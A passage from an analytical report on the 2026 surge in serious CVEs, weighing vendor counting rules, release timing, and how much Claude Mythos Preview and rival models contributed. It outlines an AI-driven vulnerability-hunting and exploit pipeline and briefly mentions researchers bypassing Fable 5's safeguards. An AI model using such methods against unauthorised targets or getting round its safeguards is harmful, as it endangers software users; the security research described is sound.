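These six are examples rather than a representative sample, so they can't show which direction is more common. But Google rated only about 110 of Chrome 149's flaws High or Critical and more than 300 Medium or Low. If CISA scored even half of the lower group 7.0 or higher, the release would add more than twice as many serious CVEs to Epoch AI's count as it would under Google's ratings. The same would have been true of earlier releases, so the difference in ratings doesn't create growth by itself. It still matters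 because Google's own searches found mostly flaws that Google rates Medium or Low.

Poleg's separate count for 20 of the vendors probably includes some of CISA's scores. His rule of accepting only the vendor's own scores would, if applied strictly, exclude Chrome records without one, yet his July total is close to Epoch AI's. He writes in his method note that he prefers the "primary" rating in NVD's data, so he may use secondary ratings, which include CISA's, when there is no primary one. If so, his count and Epoch AI's are more alike than their descriptions suggest.

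### Microsoft

Microsoft's monthly release in June was its largest ever, and published counts of its size roughly agree. Ivanti, which sells patching tools, counted 198 CVEs. *The Record Falls* (Hibbert, 2026) gave roughly 200, and Pixee's *The Week Writing Code and Finding Bugs Both Got Cheap* gave 206.

Hibbert also gives a total of 571, which includes flaws in Chromium and other third-party code. Microsoft's Edge browser is built on Chromium, so Microsoft has to pass on Chrome's fixes to Edge users, and analysts differ over whether to count those. Even counts that exclude them vary slightly with method. For the July release, Brinqa's *Patch Tuesday CVE Tracker* (2026) lists counts of 570, 621 and 622. Epoch AI assigns each CVE to the organisation that wrote the record, so a Chrome flaw that also affects Edge counts once, under Google.

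Microsoft's CVE count grew less than Chrome's. Microsoft published 843 CVEs from January to June by Kroah-Hartman's count. Subtracting June's 198 leaves an average of about 130 a month from January to May, so June was roughly 1.5 times that average. Adobe's June release had 123 CVEs by Hibbert's count, about 2.3 times its average for the previous five months.

A vendor can also publish more CVEs by lowering its threshold for what needs one. Kroah-Hartman argues that Microsoft and Apple report only the flaws they judge to be "high", whereas open-source projects report everything. He works on one of those projects, so he is hardly neutral, but if he is right, a small change in Microsoft's threshold could produce many more CVEs. Microsoft wrote in *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday*, published in May, that it was not "at this time" changing its "bug bar" or its criteria for deciding when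 a flaw needs a fix, but that it would keep evaluating them. This is the company's own account, from a month before the record release, but it is still some evidence that the rise came from finding more flaws.

Microsoft gives other reasons in the note for the larger releases. It found a larger share of the flaws itself in May than in previous months, many of them with AI, including a new scanning harness that uses several models. Outside researchers working with AI found others. Microsoft attributes the growth to years of investment and says no single model accounts for it. The credits in its advisories also suggest that the company is searching more. Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday May 2026* (2026) notes that Microsoft's WARP team first appeared in the credits in April and was credited with finding several critical flaws in May.

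### Linux

Linux published more CVEs in the first half of the year than any other vendor, about 385 a month, all for one product. This count reflects Linux's rules, under which even routine backported fixes get CVEs, more than its security.

gregkh gives the reason. The same kernel runs in phones, servers and industrial machines, and its developers have no control over how people use it. A bug that is harmless in one setting may be dangerous in another, so he considers severity "hard, if not impossible, to properly judge". If the developers can't tell which fixes matter for security, the cautious policy is to number all those that might. A company that sells a finished product knows much more about how customers use it and can leave out what it thinks is harmless.

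Both policies make sense, but their counts measure different things. Linux's count goes up when developers copy back more fixes, even if nobody has been looking harder for security flaws. Kroah-Hartman says Linux's figures look high next to those of commercial products because the commercial vendors underreport.

Linux's effect on the serious count depends on who scores its records. Linux published 2,308 CVEs between January and June, while Epoch AI's table shows only 1,650 unscored CVEs from all organisations in that period. At least 658 Linux records, or 29%, must therefore have a severity score from someone. Any that scored 7.0 or higher count as serious, even if nobody considered the fix a security discovery.

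### How release schedules move the counts

Vendors usually publish CVEs when they release fixes, so their release schedules determine which month each flaw is counted in. Microsoft releases fixes on a fixed date each month, so every month gets one main batch. A quarterly schedule concentrates CVEs in fewer months. Oracle published 445 CVEs from January to June. If those had come in two equal batches, two months would have had more than 200 each and the other four none. The monthly record before Mythos for all 21 organisations combined was only about 490 serious CVEs, so one such batch could turn an ordinary month into a record.

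Apple also publishes in large batches. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, jgamblin (2026) found 87 Apple CVEs on 25 March alone, close to a third of Apple's total for the half-year. Linux published 116 on the same day. Google published 60 Chrome CVEs on 8 April, one day after the Mythos announcement. These count as "after Mythos", although Google must have found the flaws and written the fixes earlier.

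The gap can be much longer than that. A copy of the Chrome 150 notes kept by Aix-Marseille University lists flaws that Google found on 11 March, 2 April and 3 April. The fixes reached users on 30 June. These flaws added to the summer's high counts, but Google had found them before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

Google has been releasing a Chrome milestone every four weeks, so most months have one and occasionally a month has two. June had two, Chrome 149 at the start and Chrome 150 on the last day. Google is moving to a two-week cycle, which should make its monthly counts more even.

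A record can also be published after the release. Chrome 142 shipped on 28 October 2025, but the record for one of its flaws is dated 10 November in GCVE's copy (GCVE, 2025), so it counts in November. By June 2026 the delay was usually about a day, which would place the Chrome 150 records on the boundary between June and July.

That boundary makes a big difference to Chrome's June count. Recast Software's *June 2026 Third Party Vulnerabilities and Patches* (2026) counted 967 Chrome fixes in the month's seven releases, of which 862 were in Chrome 149 and 150. Subtracting Chrome 149's 429 leaves 433 for Chrome 150. Chrome contributed at most about 534 CVEs to June if Chrome 150's records came out in July, but could have contributed up to 967 if they came out on 30 June.

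Kroah-Hartman's count points to June. He has 1,584 Chrome CVEs for the first half of the year. Without Chrome 150, about 1,050 of them would have to come from January to May, which is nearly as many as Google can have fixed in all 23 milestones before Chrome 149. That seems implausible, so he must have included at least a large part of Chrome 150. (He may have run his count a day or two into July.)

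In its August update, Epoch AI (2026) put June's total at around 1,550 serious CVEs. Even if all 967 Chrome fixes had become High or Critical CVEs that month, about 583 would remain, more than the pre-Mythos record of roughly 490, which included Chrome. Microsoft's 198 and Adobe's 123 could account for at most 321 of those 583, so at least another 260 or so came from the other organisations and Google's other products. The true number is probably higher, since some of Chrome's flaws surely scored below 7.0.

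## How a flaw found by Mythos becomes a public record

Flaws that Claude Mythos Preview finds reach the CVE register in two ways. A vendor can run the model on its own products, fix the flaws it finds and write the CVE records itself. Or Anthropic can run the model on open-source software and report the flaws to the people who maintain the code. Anthropic publishes detailed counts from its own search, but that search can account for only a small part of June's record. Vendors' searches probably contributed far more, but their CVEs often don't show which model, if any, found the flaw.

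### From source code to CVE

One flaw that Mythos found and that later received a CVE was in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. The flaw let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity, so a fake bank site could look genuine.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic looks for such flaws. A researcher puts a program and its source code in a container, a sealed environment with no internet connection, and asks the model to find a vulnerability. The model ranks the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain interesting bugs. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest-ranked ones. Each copy reads the code, hypothesizes what could go wrong and runs the program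 to test this, repeating the process as needed. It then either reports that it found nothing or writes a bug report with steps to reproduce the problem. Another copy reads the report and filters out bugs that are real but trivial. For OpenBSD, a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw.

The test is most reliable for memory errors such as buffer overflows, because a tool called AddressSanitizer detects illegal memory access while the program runs. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in Firefox, and all of them proved real. A mistake in a program's permission rules is harder to confirm this way, because nothing crashes and whether the behaviour is a flaw depends on what the designers intended.

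At this stage the bug is a candidate finding, meaning no person has confirmed it. Anthropic sends many candidates to one of six outside security firms, prioritizing the most serious. The firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real, rates its severity again and writes a report. The maintainer receives the report privately and gets time to fix the flaw before anyone publishes the details, a practice called coordinated disclosure.

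The maintainer then decides whether to fix the flaw and whether to publish an advisory. A CNA may issue a CVE number. Many open-source projects also publish a GitHub Security Advisory, a notice on the code-hosting site GitHub with its own identifier and sometimes a CVE number. By 22 May, according to Anthropic, the wolfSSL flaw had a patch and a number, CVE-2026-5194. Most candidates are still far from having either.

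### The dashboard's counts

On 22 May, Anthropic (2026) opened a public dashboard for its search for flaws in open-source software. It had reported flaws to 281 projects by then, and to 680 by 2 November.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
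| Reported to maintainers after that review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Public identifiers | 88 advisories | 230 CVEs and 503 GitHub advisories |

The firms more than tripled the number of findings they had reviewed, but the model produced candidates even faster, so the number without an outside review rose from 21,119 to 31,590. By November, the firms had also confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic had reported after their review. Some of those must be duplicates of known bugs, which need no report, but Anthropic says it is also holding back many real ones because it lacks the capacity to report them.

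Nearly two thirds of the reports went directly to maintainers without the outside check. In May, Anthropic said these maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. By November, it listed such requests as only one of its reasons for reporting directly. Its current policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, still says that its reports generally reflect findings that a human researcher has reviewed and confirmed. That can only be true if Anthropic's own staff check many of the direct reports, which may contain false positives, according to the dashboard.

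The two columns are not perfectly comparable. The May counts cover only Mythos Preview, while the November counts include other Claude models. The 88 advisories in May were for flaws with a known patch, but the November figure also includes identifiers for unpatched flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the totals for reported, directly reported and acknowledged findings fell from October to November because many reports turned out to be duplicates.

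### How many of the findings are real

A true-positive rate of 94.2% means that an outside firm judged 94.2% of the findings to be real bugs. Not all of these were new vulnerabilities that needed a fix. Anthropic also counts bugs that someone else had already reported, and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because, for example, the affected code is hard to reach. Neither kind is likely to produce a new CVE.

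The rate also applies only to the findings that the firms reviewed. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a warning from Echo, a software supply chain company, that the 1,900 findings reviewed by May were probably not a random sample. Anthropic's numbers strongly support this. Its May update describes the review of 1,752 findings that the model had rated High or Critical. These must be the great majority of the findings reviewed by then, yet only 27% of the candidates had such a rating.

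Of those 1,752 findings, 1,587 were real (90.6%) and 1,094 were both real and High or Critical (62.4%). Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 candidates that the model had rated High or Critical, and estimated that nearly 3,900 of them would be confirmed as real and High or Critical. This assumes that the unreviewed candidates are as likely to be confirmed as the reviewed ones, so the estimate is too high if the firms started with the most convincing reports.

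In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck doubts the true-positive rate for other reasons. Garrity points to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, whose lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received five findings from Mythos. Three were false positives, one was a bug with no effect on security and one was a vulnerability. The case shows that maintainers' judgements can differ from the model's, but five findings from one project are too few to overturn a rate based on thousands.

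Garrity also notes that in early September Anthropic's ledger, its public list of findings reported or awaiting a report, had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). This is weaker evidence, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when an edited version replaces it, and duplicates can be real bugs.

### How the severity ratings held up

The outside firms mostly agree with the model's severity ratings. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that reviewers had given exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases. On the November dashboard, agreement was 88% across 1,868 findings, but much lower for those the model rated Critical.

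| Claude's rating | Findings | Same rating from the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) |
| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) |
| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) |

The firms changed most of the Critical ratings they rejected to High, which would not affect Epoch AI's combined count of High and Critical flaws. When the two levels are combined, the firms upheld 96% of the model's ratings in November, compared with 62.4% in May. Part of the gap is due to false positives, which the May figure includes and the November figure leaves out. But even among the real bugs in May, the firms upheld only 69%.

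The model's ratings may have improved since then, but selection is at least as likely an explanation. The November comparison covers only findings on the ledger, and Anthropic prioritises serious flaws when it reports to maintainers, so a finding that a firm downgraded to Medium is less likely to appear on the ledger.

Maintainers disagree with the model much more often. Garrity found that, among findings both had rated by early September, Claude rated 91.5% High or Critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. According to Help Net Security, Echo compared the model's ratings of 27 findings with CVEs to those of maintainers and independent scorers. The ratings differed in 14 cases, and the model's was too high in 13 of them. Of the eight findings the model rated Critical, only one kept that rating.

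One of the downgraded flaws was in Temporal, software that coordinates tasks across servers. The model rated it Critical because an attacker could control other users' workflows. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3, or Low, because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential and could affect only workflows they knew about. In CVSS terms, the ratings differed on the privileges an attack requires and the harm it does, both of which are hard to judge from source code alone. Maintainers know how people use their software, so their ratings deserve more weight here, although they may prefer not to call their own bugs critical. Garrity complains that Anthropic doesn't publish the CVSS answers behind its ratings, which would show where the disagreements come from.

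Because of these disagreements, the number of findings the model rates "High or Critical" can't be used to forecast the number of High or Critical CVEs. Epoch AI's figure doesn't use the model's ratings.

### Why 5,087 reports led to 230 CVEs

Most of the 5,087 reported flaws have no public identifier because they have no fix. By November, Anthropic knew of patches for only 629 of them. Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, and others publish a GitHub advisory without a CVE. A flaw can have both a GitHub advisory and a CVE, so the 733 identifiers belong to fewer than 733 flaws.

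Findings and identifiers also don't match one to one. One advisory for FreeRDP, a remote desktop program, covers three of Anthropic's findings, while one finding in wolfSSL has two CVEs. Garrity also counted 18 findings that were patched before Anthropic reported them, apparently including the Temporal flaw. Anthropic's reports can't be the reason for those fixes, even though the ledger links the findings to CVEs.

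Anthropic names only 95 of the 230 CVEs. The rest either belong to findings still within their disclosure window or await publication by their CNA. Eight of the 95 cover flaws in products from the 21 notable organizations: three in Cisco's antivirus program ClamAV, two in Linux, and one each in OpenSSL, Mozilla's NSS cryptography library and Amazon's Firecracker. A few more could count towards the 21 if Red Hat wrote the records, since it also assigns CVEs to flaws in other open-source projects. Even if all 230 had been serious flaws in the 21 organizations' products and had been published in June, they would have made up only 15% of the roughly 1,550 that Epoch AI's August version gives for that month.

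### Mozilla's 271 Firefox bugs

Vendors that search their own products decide how to assign CVEs to the bugs they find, and Mozilla's method hides most of what Mythos Preview found. Firefox 150, released on 21 April, fixed 271 bugs that Mozilla had found with the model. Mozilla's advisory (2026) now lists 43 CVEs for that release, only three of which credit Claude. SecurityWeek concluded in *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* that many of the 271 were probably minor or didn't qualify for a CVE.

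That was a sensible guess, but it was wrong. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), from May, explains that the company groups bugs found by its own staff into "rollup" CVEs. Firefox 150 had three:

| CVE | Bugs covered |
|---|---|
| CVE-2026-6784 | 154 |
| CVE-2026-6785 | 55 |
| CVE-2026-6786 | 107 |
| Total | 316 |

The total is higher than 271 because the rollups also include bugs that Mozilla found by other means, such as fuzzing, manual inspection and other models. The 271 bugs therefore share three CVEs with about 45 others. These records credit Mozilla's staff and mention neither Anthropic nor its model. Three other CVEs in the advisory do credit Claude, but they are for flaws that Anthropic had reported separately a couple of months earlier. Searching the advisory for Claude would therefore turn up none of the 271 bugs.

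Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 Firefox 150 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. If each had received its own CVE, with a CVSS score matching Mozilla's rating, these bugs alone would have added 180 serious CVEs to April's count. That is more than a third of the pre-Mythos record for all 21 organisations, which was roughly 490 in the August version. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

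Mozilla does give a separate CVE number to each flaw that outsiders report. In February, Anthropic reported flaws it had found with an earlier model, which led to 22 CVEs in Firefox 148, according to SC Media. After Anthropic's first report, Mozilla invited it to send further findings in bulk without checking them by hand. Once Mozilla had fixed these flaws, it built its own system for running the models. The number of bugs found then rose sharply, but they produced fewer CVEs because Mozilla's own staff were finding them.

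Google now appears to assign a number to nearly every flaw it fixes in Chrome, so Epoch AI's count reflects most of the growth in fixed Chrome flaws. The count reflects very little of the growth in fixed Firefox flaws.

Even a separate CVE with a named finder may not show that a model was involved. On its dashboard, Anthropic claims CVE-2026-6772, the flaw in Mozilla's NSS library, as one of its findings. Mozilla's advisory credits a reporter called sseehra and doesn't mention Anthropic or Claude. That person may have worked for one of the review firms or found the flaw independently.

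### Partners and the 10,000 flaws

Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how the company, a Glasswing partner outside Epoch AI's 21, scanned the code of more than 130 of its products. The company's May advisories contained 26 CVEs covering 75 issues, compared with fewer than five CVEs in a normal month. AI models found most of the issues. The models included Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, but the company doesn't say which model found which flaw. It recommends using several models because each misses flaws that others find.

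Partners could initially say less about their findings. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had changed the programme's terms to let them share key information outside it, after pressure from lawmakers and others who argued that secrecy put smaller organisations at a disadvantage.

The best-known number from Project Glasswing, more than 10,000 High or Critical vulnerabilities, comes from these partners. Anthropic's update of 22 May is slightly confusing on this point because it first credits the total to Anthropic and about 50 partners together, then to the partners collectively. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), from 2 June, also credits the partners. The 6,202 serious candidates from open-source projects are a separate figure.

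Nobody can check the 10,000 from public records. Anthropic gives no breakdown by partner and doesn't say who rated the flaws or how many a person had confirmed. If the partners relied on the model's ratings, the disagreements with open-source maintainers suggest that a good share of the 10,000 might be less serious than rated. One partner, Cloudflare, which runs a network that speeds up and protects websites, said it found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them High or Critical, and considered the rate of false positives better than that of human testers.

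Most of the 10,000 flaws can't have appeared as separate CVEs by the end of June. The 5 December version of Epoch AI's table shows 9,933 serious CVEs across all CNAs from April to June. That is fewer than the partners' total, and many of those CVEs came from organisations with no access to the model. The partners may have grouped many flaws under one CVE, as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks did, or may still have been working on fixes. Other flaws may have been in systems that a company runs on its own servers. The company can fix these without asking customers to install anything, and may see no need for a CVE.

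### Disclosure deadlines and the June record

Anthropic's disclosure policy limits how long a maintainer can keep one of its reports secret. Under the version that applied in June, Anthropic aimed to publish details 90 days after reporting a flaw, or once a patch came out if that was sooner. It generally waited 45 days after a patch before giving the full technical details. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, considers these two rules contradictory. They are compatible if the earlier publication is a short notice and the later one a full description, but the policy doesn't make that clear. Either way, a maintainer can publish a CVE as soon as the fix is ready.

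The 90-day limit cannot have caused much of June's rise, because only flaws that Anthropic had reported between 3 March and 1 April reached it that month. A flaw reported on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, did not reach it until 6 July. In early June, Garrity counted ten findings on the ledger that had passed 90 days and 168 that would do so within the next 30 days. Anthropic had not yet revealed the ten, so the deadline was not strict in practice. A CNA also does not have to have a CVE record ready when Anthropic publishes a flaw.

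More of the effect of Anthropic's own search should appear after June. At least 3,491 of the 5,087 reports went out after 22 May, so their 90-day periods ended no earlier than 20 August.

The policy doesn't cover flaws that vendors find in their own products. A partner that received Mythos Preview in late March and spent two or three months confirming flaws, writing patches and preparing a release would have published its CVEs in June, regardless of Anthropic's deadlines.

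Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), dated 16 November, cuts the 90-day disclosure limit to 30 days for High and Critical flaws and 45 days for all others. The new limits apply to flaws reported from 1 January 2027, and Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 after a patch before publishing full details. According to IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic reasons that the 90-day limit was based on the assumption that a flaw would stay secret and that nobody else was likely to find it, and that AI has made both less likely. Maintainers with serious flaws already past the 90 days get another 30 days to fix them, and from 1 January Anthropic will begin publishing those that remain unfixed.

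## How much of the rise is due to Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview very probably added to June's record, but nobody outside the companies involved can say by how much. "Due to Mythos" could mean either that the model found a flaw or that the flaw would not have become public by June without the model. A flaw that Mythos found in May might have turned up in June anyway, in a search with another model. And a vendor that read Anthropic's announcement and hurried to scan its code with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may have published flaws it would otherwise have missed, though Mythos found none of them. Anthropic claimed some of this indirect influence in its May update, writing that Project Glasswing had already spurred many other organisations to search their own code with generally available models.

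### The case for Mythos

The number of serious CVEs jumped soon after large vendors got Mythos, a powerful new tool for finding flaws. In the August version of its figures, Epoch AI counted around 1,550 in June, compared with a pre-Mythos record of roughly 490, which leaves about 1,060 to explain.

Many of the 21 organisations had Mythos early enough that it could have contributed to the rise. Seven were launch partners, and Mozilla has described using it on Firefox. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google, Cisco, NVIDIA and Microsoft, had access to the model in early June.

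The partners' reported results are also large enough to account for much of the excess. According to Anthropic's May update, most of the roughly 50 initial partners had each found hundreds of High or Critical flaws in their own software within a month, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. If the seven launch partners among the 21 had each found just 200 serious flaws and published half of them as separate CVEs in June, those 700 CVEs would make up two thirds of the excess.

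Anthropic gives no breakdown by vendor, though, so this comparison only checks that the sizes are compatible. Most of the testimony also reached the public through Anthropic, and Epoch AI points out that the partners aren't neutral because they received free credits for the model.

### A rise that had already begun

Mythos can't explain how the rise started. Poleg found that serious CVEs from 20 of the 21 vendors were already rising in February and March. Anthropic wrote on 7 April that many partners had been using the model "for several weeks". Some of their fixes could therefore have been included in March's count, but they could hardly have been included in February's.

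Vendors were already using older models to search for vulnerabilities by then. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla as saying that the Firefox team had been using frontier models to look for flaws since February. Google reported that Chrome had received more bug reports by March than in all of 2025, although a bug report can be a duplicate or wrong.

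The later growth was much steeper. The 21 organisations published at most 490 serious CVEs in March and around 1,550 in June. A new model may have sped up a rise that older models had started, but other explanations fit the pattern about as well. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and GPT-5.5-Cyber two weeks later, so from May onwards the monthly counts can't separate the effects of the two companies' models.

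### Writing exploits and finding flaws

Anthropic's announcement described a leap in both finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them. In June, Epoch AI gathered the public evidence on each and found a clear leap only in writing exploits.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index, the Cyber-ECI, and compared new models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), a level otherwise expected around November. GPT-5.5 scored 2 to 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). The two intervals overlap slightly, but some individual tests show a clearer gap between Mythos Preview and other models. In Cooling Tower, a simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed the full attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it.

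These scores are for the version that Glasswing partners had in April. An earlier version was roughly level with GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI thinks this is one reason some people saw no difference between the two companies' models. Another reason is that many older benchmarks had become too easy to separate strong models.

Most of the tests in the index start with a known vulnerability. In ExploitGym, for example, the model gets descriptions of 898 real flaws and has to use each one to take control of the affected program. A high score shows that a model is good at using flaws. But a CVE only requires somebody to find and describe a flaw, so being 7 months ahead at writing exploits doesn't directly lead to more CVEs.

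Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was hard enough to separate the best models. The closest substitute was a private Anthropic test called OSS-Fuzz, in which a model has to find flaws and then exploit them. Mythos Preview caused at least a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, which is publicly available. This 1.25-fold advantage is modest next to a threefold rise in CVEs. The comparison probably understates what partners gained in April, because the best Claude model they could use before then was the older Opus 4.6. A success rate on a fixed set of tasks also doesn't measure how many flaws a model would find in a large codebase.

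Skill at writing exploits can still raise the number of CVEs indirectly. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so a person doesn't have to. Suppose a security team has time to check 100 reports a month. Raising the share of correct reports from 30% to 90% would raise the number of flaws the team confirms from 30 to 90, even if the model were no better at spotting flaws.

Epoch AI similarly judged that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Epoch AI could not tell how much more the model would find on a fixed budget, because Project Glasswing probably brought a surge in spending at the same time.

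### Firefox and curl

Firefox offers the best comparison of an older model with Mythos at a single organisation. Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and Mythos Preview led to 271 in Firefox 150, about 12 times as many. Mythos Preview's task was also harder, because Mozilla had already fixed the vulnerabilities Opus 4.6 found.

However, Mozilla also changed how it searched. Anthropic ran the first search and sent Mozilla the results, but by April Mozilla had its own system for running models across the code. Without figures for what each search cost, nobody can say how much of the difference came from the model. Mozilla also credits "other AI models" alongside Mythos Preview for its fixes that spring. It used "an early version" of Mythos Preview for the 271, but does not specify which one. If it was the early version that scored close to GPT-5.5, other companies' models might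 have done nearly as well.

Mozilla said it had not seen any bugs that an elite human researcher could not have found, according to SecurityWeek. Mythos could still have greatly increased the count, since elite researchers are scarce and a model can run in thousands of copies. But Firefox adds very little to Epoch AI's figure, because Mozilla grouped its 271 bugs under three CVEs.

The curl project had the opposite experience. Stenberg, its lead developer, wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se (2026), that he signed up for access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation and waited for weeks. Eventually someone else ran the model on curl's roughly 178,000 lines of code and sent him a report. Curl's security team spent several hours reviewing the report's five "confirmed" vulnerabilities and accepted one, which it rated low in severity. Three were false positives that described behaviour already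 explained in curl's documentation. The report also described about twenty bugs unrelated to security, with few false positives.

By then Stenberg's team had spent most of a year working through results from other AI tools, mainly AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security. Those results had led to 200 to 300 fixes and probably a dozen or more CVEs. He concluded that the excitement around Mythos was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found more advanced flaws than the earlier tools had.

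Curl is a hard test because the first good tool to examine a program finds the easy bugs, leaving fewer for later tools. Stenberg acknowledges that it is only one codebase, and one scan by an unnamed person shows little about what the model could do with more attempts. Epoch AI reads the result as a sign that earlier tools had found everything Mythos could have found. That goes a bit too far, because researchers sent in more suspected flaws while Stenberg was drafting his post. Curl does show that a project could get much of the benefit of AI searching before Mythos existed. Most of the 21 organisations have far more code than curl, and much of it has probably had less scrutiny, so any new model had more to find there.

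### What small models could find

Stanislav Fort is the founder of AISLE, which sells a competing system for finding and fixing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes isolating the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased and giving it to small, cheap models.

One test used a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that gives an attacker complete control of a machine. The flaw is a buffer overflow, in which the program copies a credential of up to 400 bytes into a space with only 96 bytes left. All eight models detected it, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder, because detecting it requires reasoning about how very large numbers wrap round to negative ones. Only one of the eight models worked out the whole attack.

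After Fort published these results, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran both versions three times on a set of models. Six of them completed every run:

| Model | Found the flaw in the original code | Recognised the repaired code as safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
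| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |

The models raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs on repaired code. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would also have found the original flaw in every run, so for most of these models the perfect detection score is weak evidence that they can recognize the flaw. The exception is GPT-OSS-120b, which was right about both the original and the repaired code and also solved the OpenBSD flaw, at a tiny fraction of the cost of Mythos.

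Fort acknowledges the other limits. His models were given the right function, often with a hint about what to look for, and had no tools for running code. A real search starts with the whole program. Fort argues that good surrounding software can narrow the search, and that cheap models can then check everything. But at that scale, even a low error rate produces many false alarms. If ten functions out of 10,000 contain a flaw, a model that wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones produces about 500 false alarms along with the ten real finds.

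AISLE's record on live software is better evidence for his case than the small-model tests. Since mid-2025, it has used various models to find more than 180 flaws that received CVEs, in over 30 projects. Fifteen were in OpenSSL, one of Epoch AI's 21, including all 12 in a single security release. Vendors therefore did not need Mythos to find serious flaws in heavily studied code. But this record doesn't show whether they could have matched the rate of June 2026 without it, since AISLE's 180 took most of a year and the June total was 1,060.

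### Money and other tools

Anthropic offered Glasswing participants up to $100 million in credits. Its thousand-run search of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, so the full amount would pay for at least 5,000 searches of that size. With that much to spend, participants would presumably have found many flaws with an older model too. Epoch AI similarly wrote in July that easier discovery "almost certainly" explained some of the rise, but that greater interest in finding bugs might also explain part of it.

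XBOW, a security company with early access, came closest to comparing models on equal terms. It told Anthropic that Mythos Preview was a large step up on its own test of attacks on websites and had unprecedented precision "on a token-for-token basis". But Mythos tokens cost several times as much as those of Opus 4.6, according to Fort, so a comparison at equal spending would favour Mythos less. XBOW's test is also private, and Epoch AI could not confirm how it works.

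Several of the 21 organisations had their own tools, such as Google's Gemini-based search of Chrome and Microsoft's multi-model scanner. Microsoft wrote in May that the growth in reports was "not driven by any one model or any one change". As a Glasswing partner with its own AI products to promote, Microsoft has some reason to spread the credit, but it is also better placed than any outsider to know what caused the growth.

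Google matters most here because Chrome makes up so much of the total. Google shipped up to 967 Chrome fixes in June. If half of them became serious CVEs, they would account for about 480, or 45% of the excess. Google has not disclosed how many of the flaws Gemini found and how many Mythos found. Garrity suspects a combination of the two but found no confirmation. Mythos's share of June's rise could therefore be tens of percentage points higher or lower, depending on how many of the Chrome flaws it found.

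Independent researchers also added to the count. Naveen Sunkavally used Claude and what he called "a couple of basic prompts" to find a flaw in Apache's ActiveMQ, software that passes messages between programs. He described the work as 80% Claude and does not mention needing Mythos. The CVE counts towards the total for Apache, one of the 21. Companies also searched their own code with generally available models. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, its customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

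Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three older models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could all identify the several software flaws that Amazon researchers had found with Fable 5 after bypassing its safeguards. Anthropic made this case in June while trying to get Fable 5 back on sale, so it had an obvious interest in the result. It had also described the flaws as minor, so the result shows little about whether older models can find harder ones.

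### The CVEs that credit Anthropic

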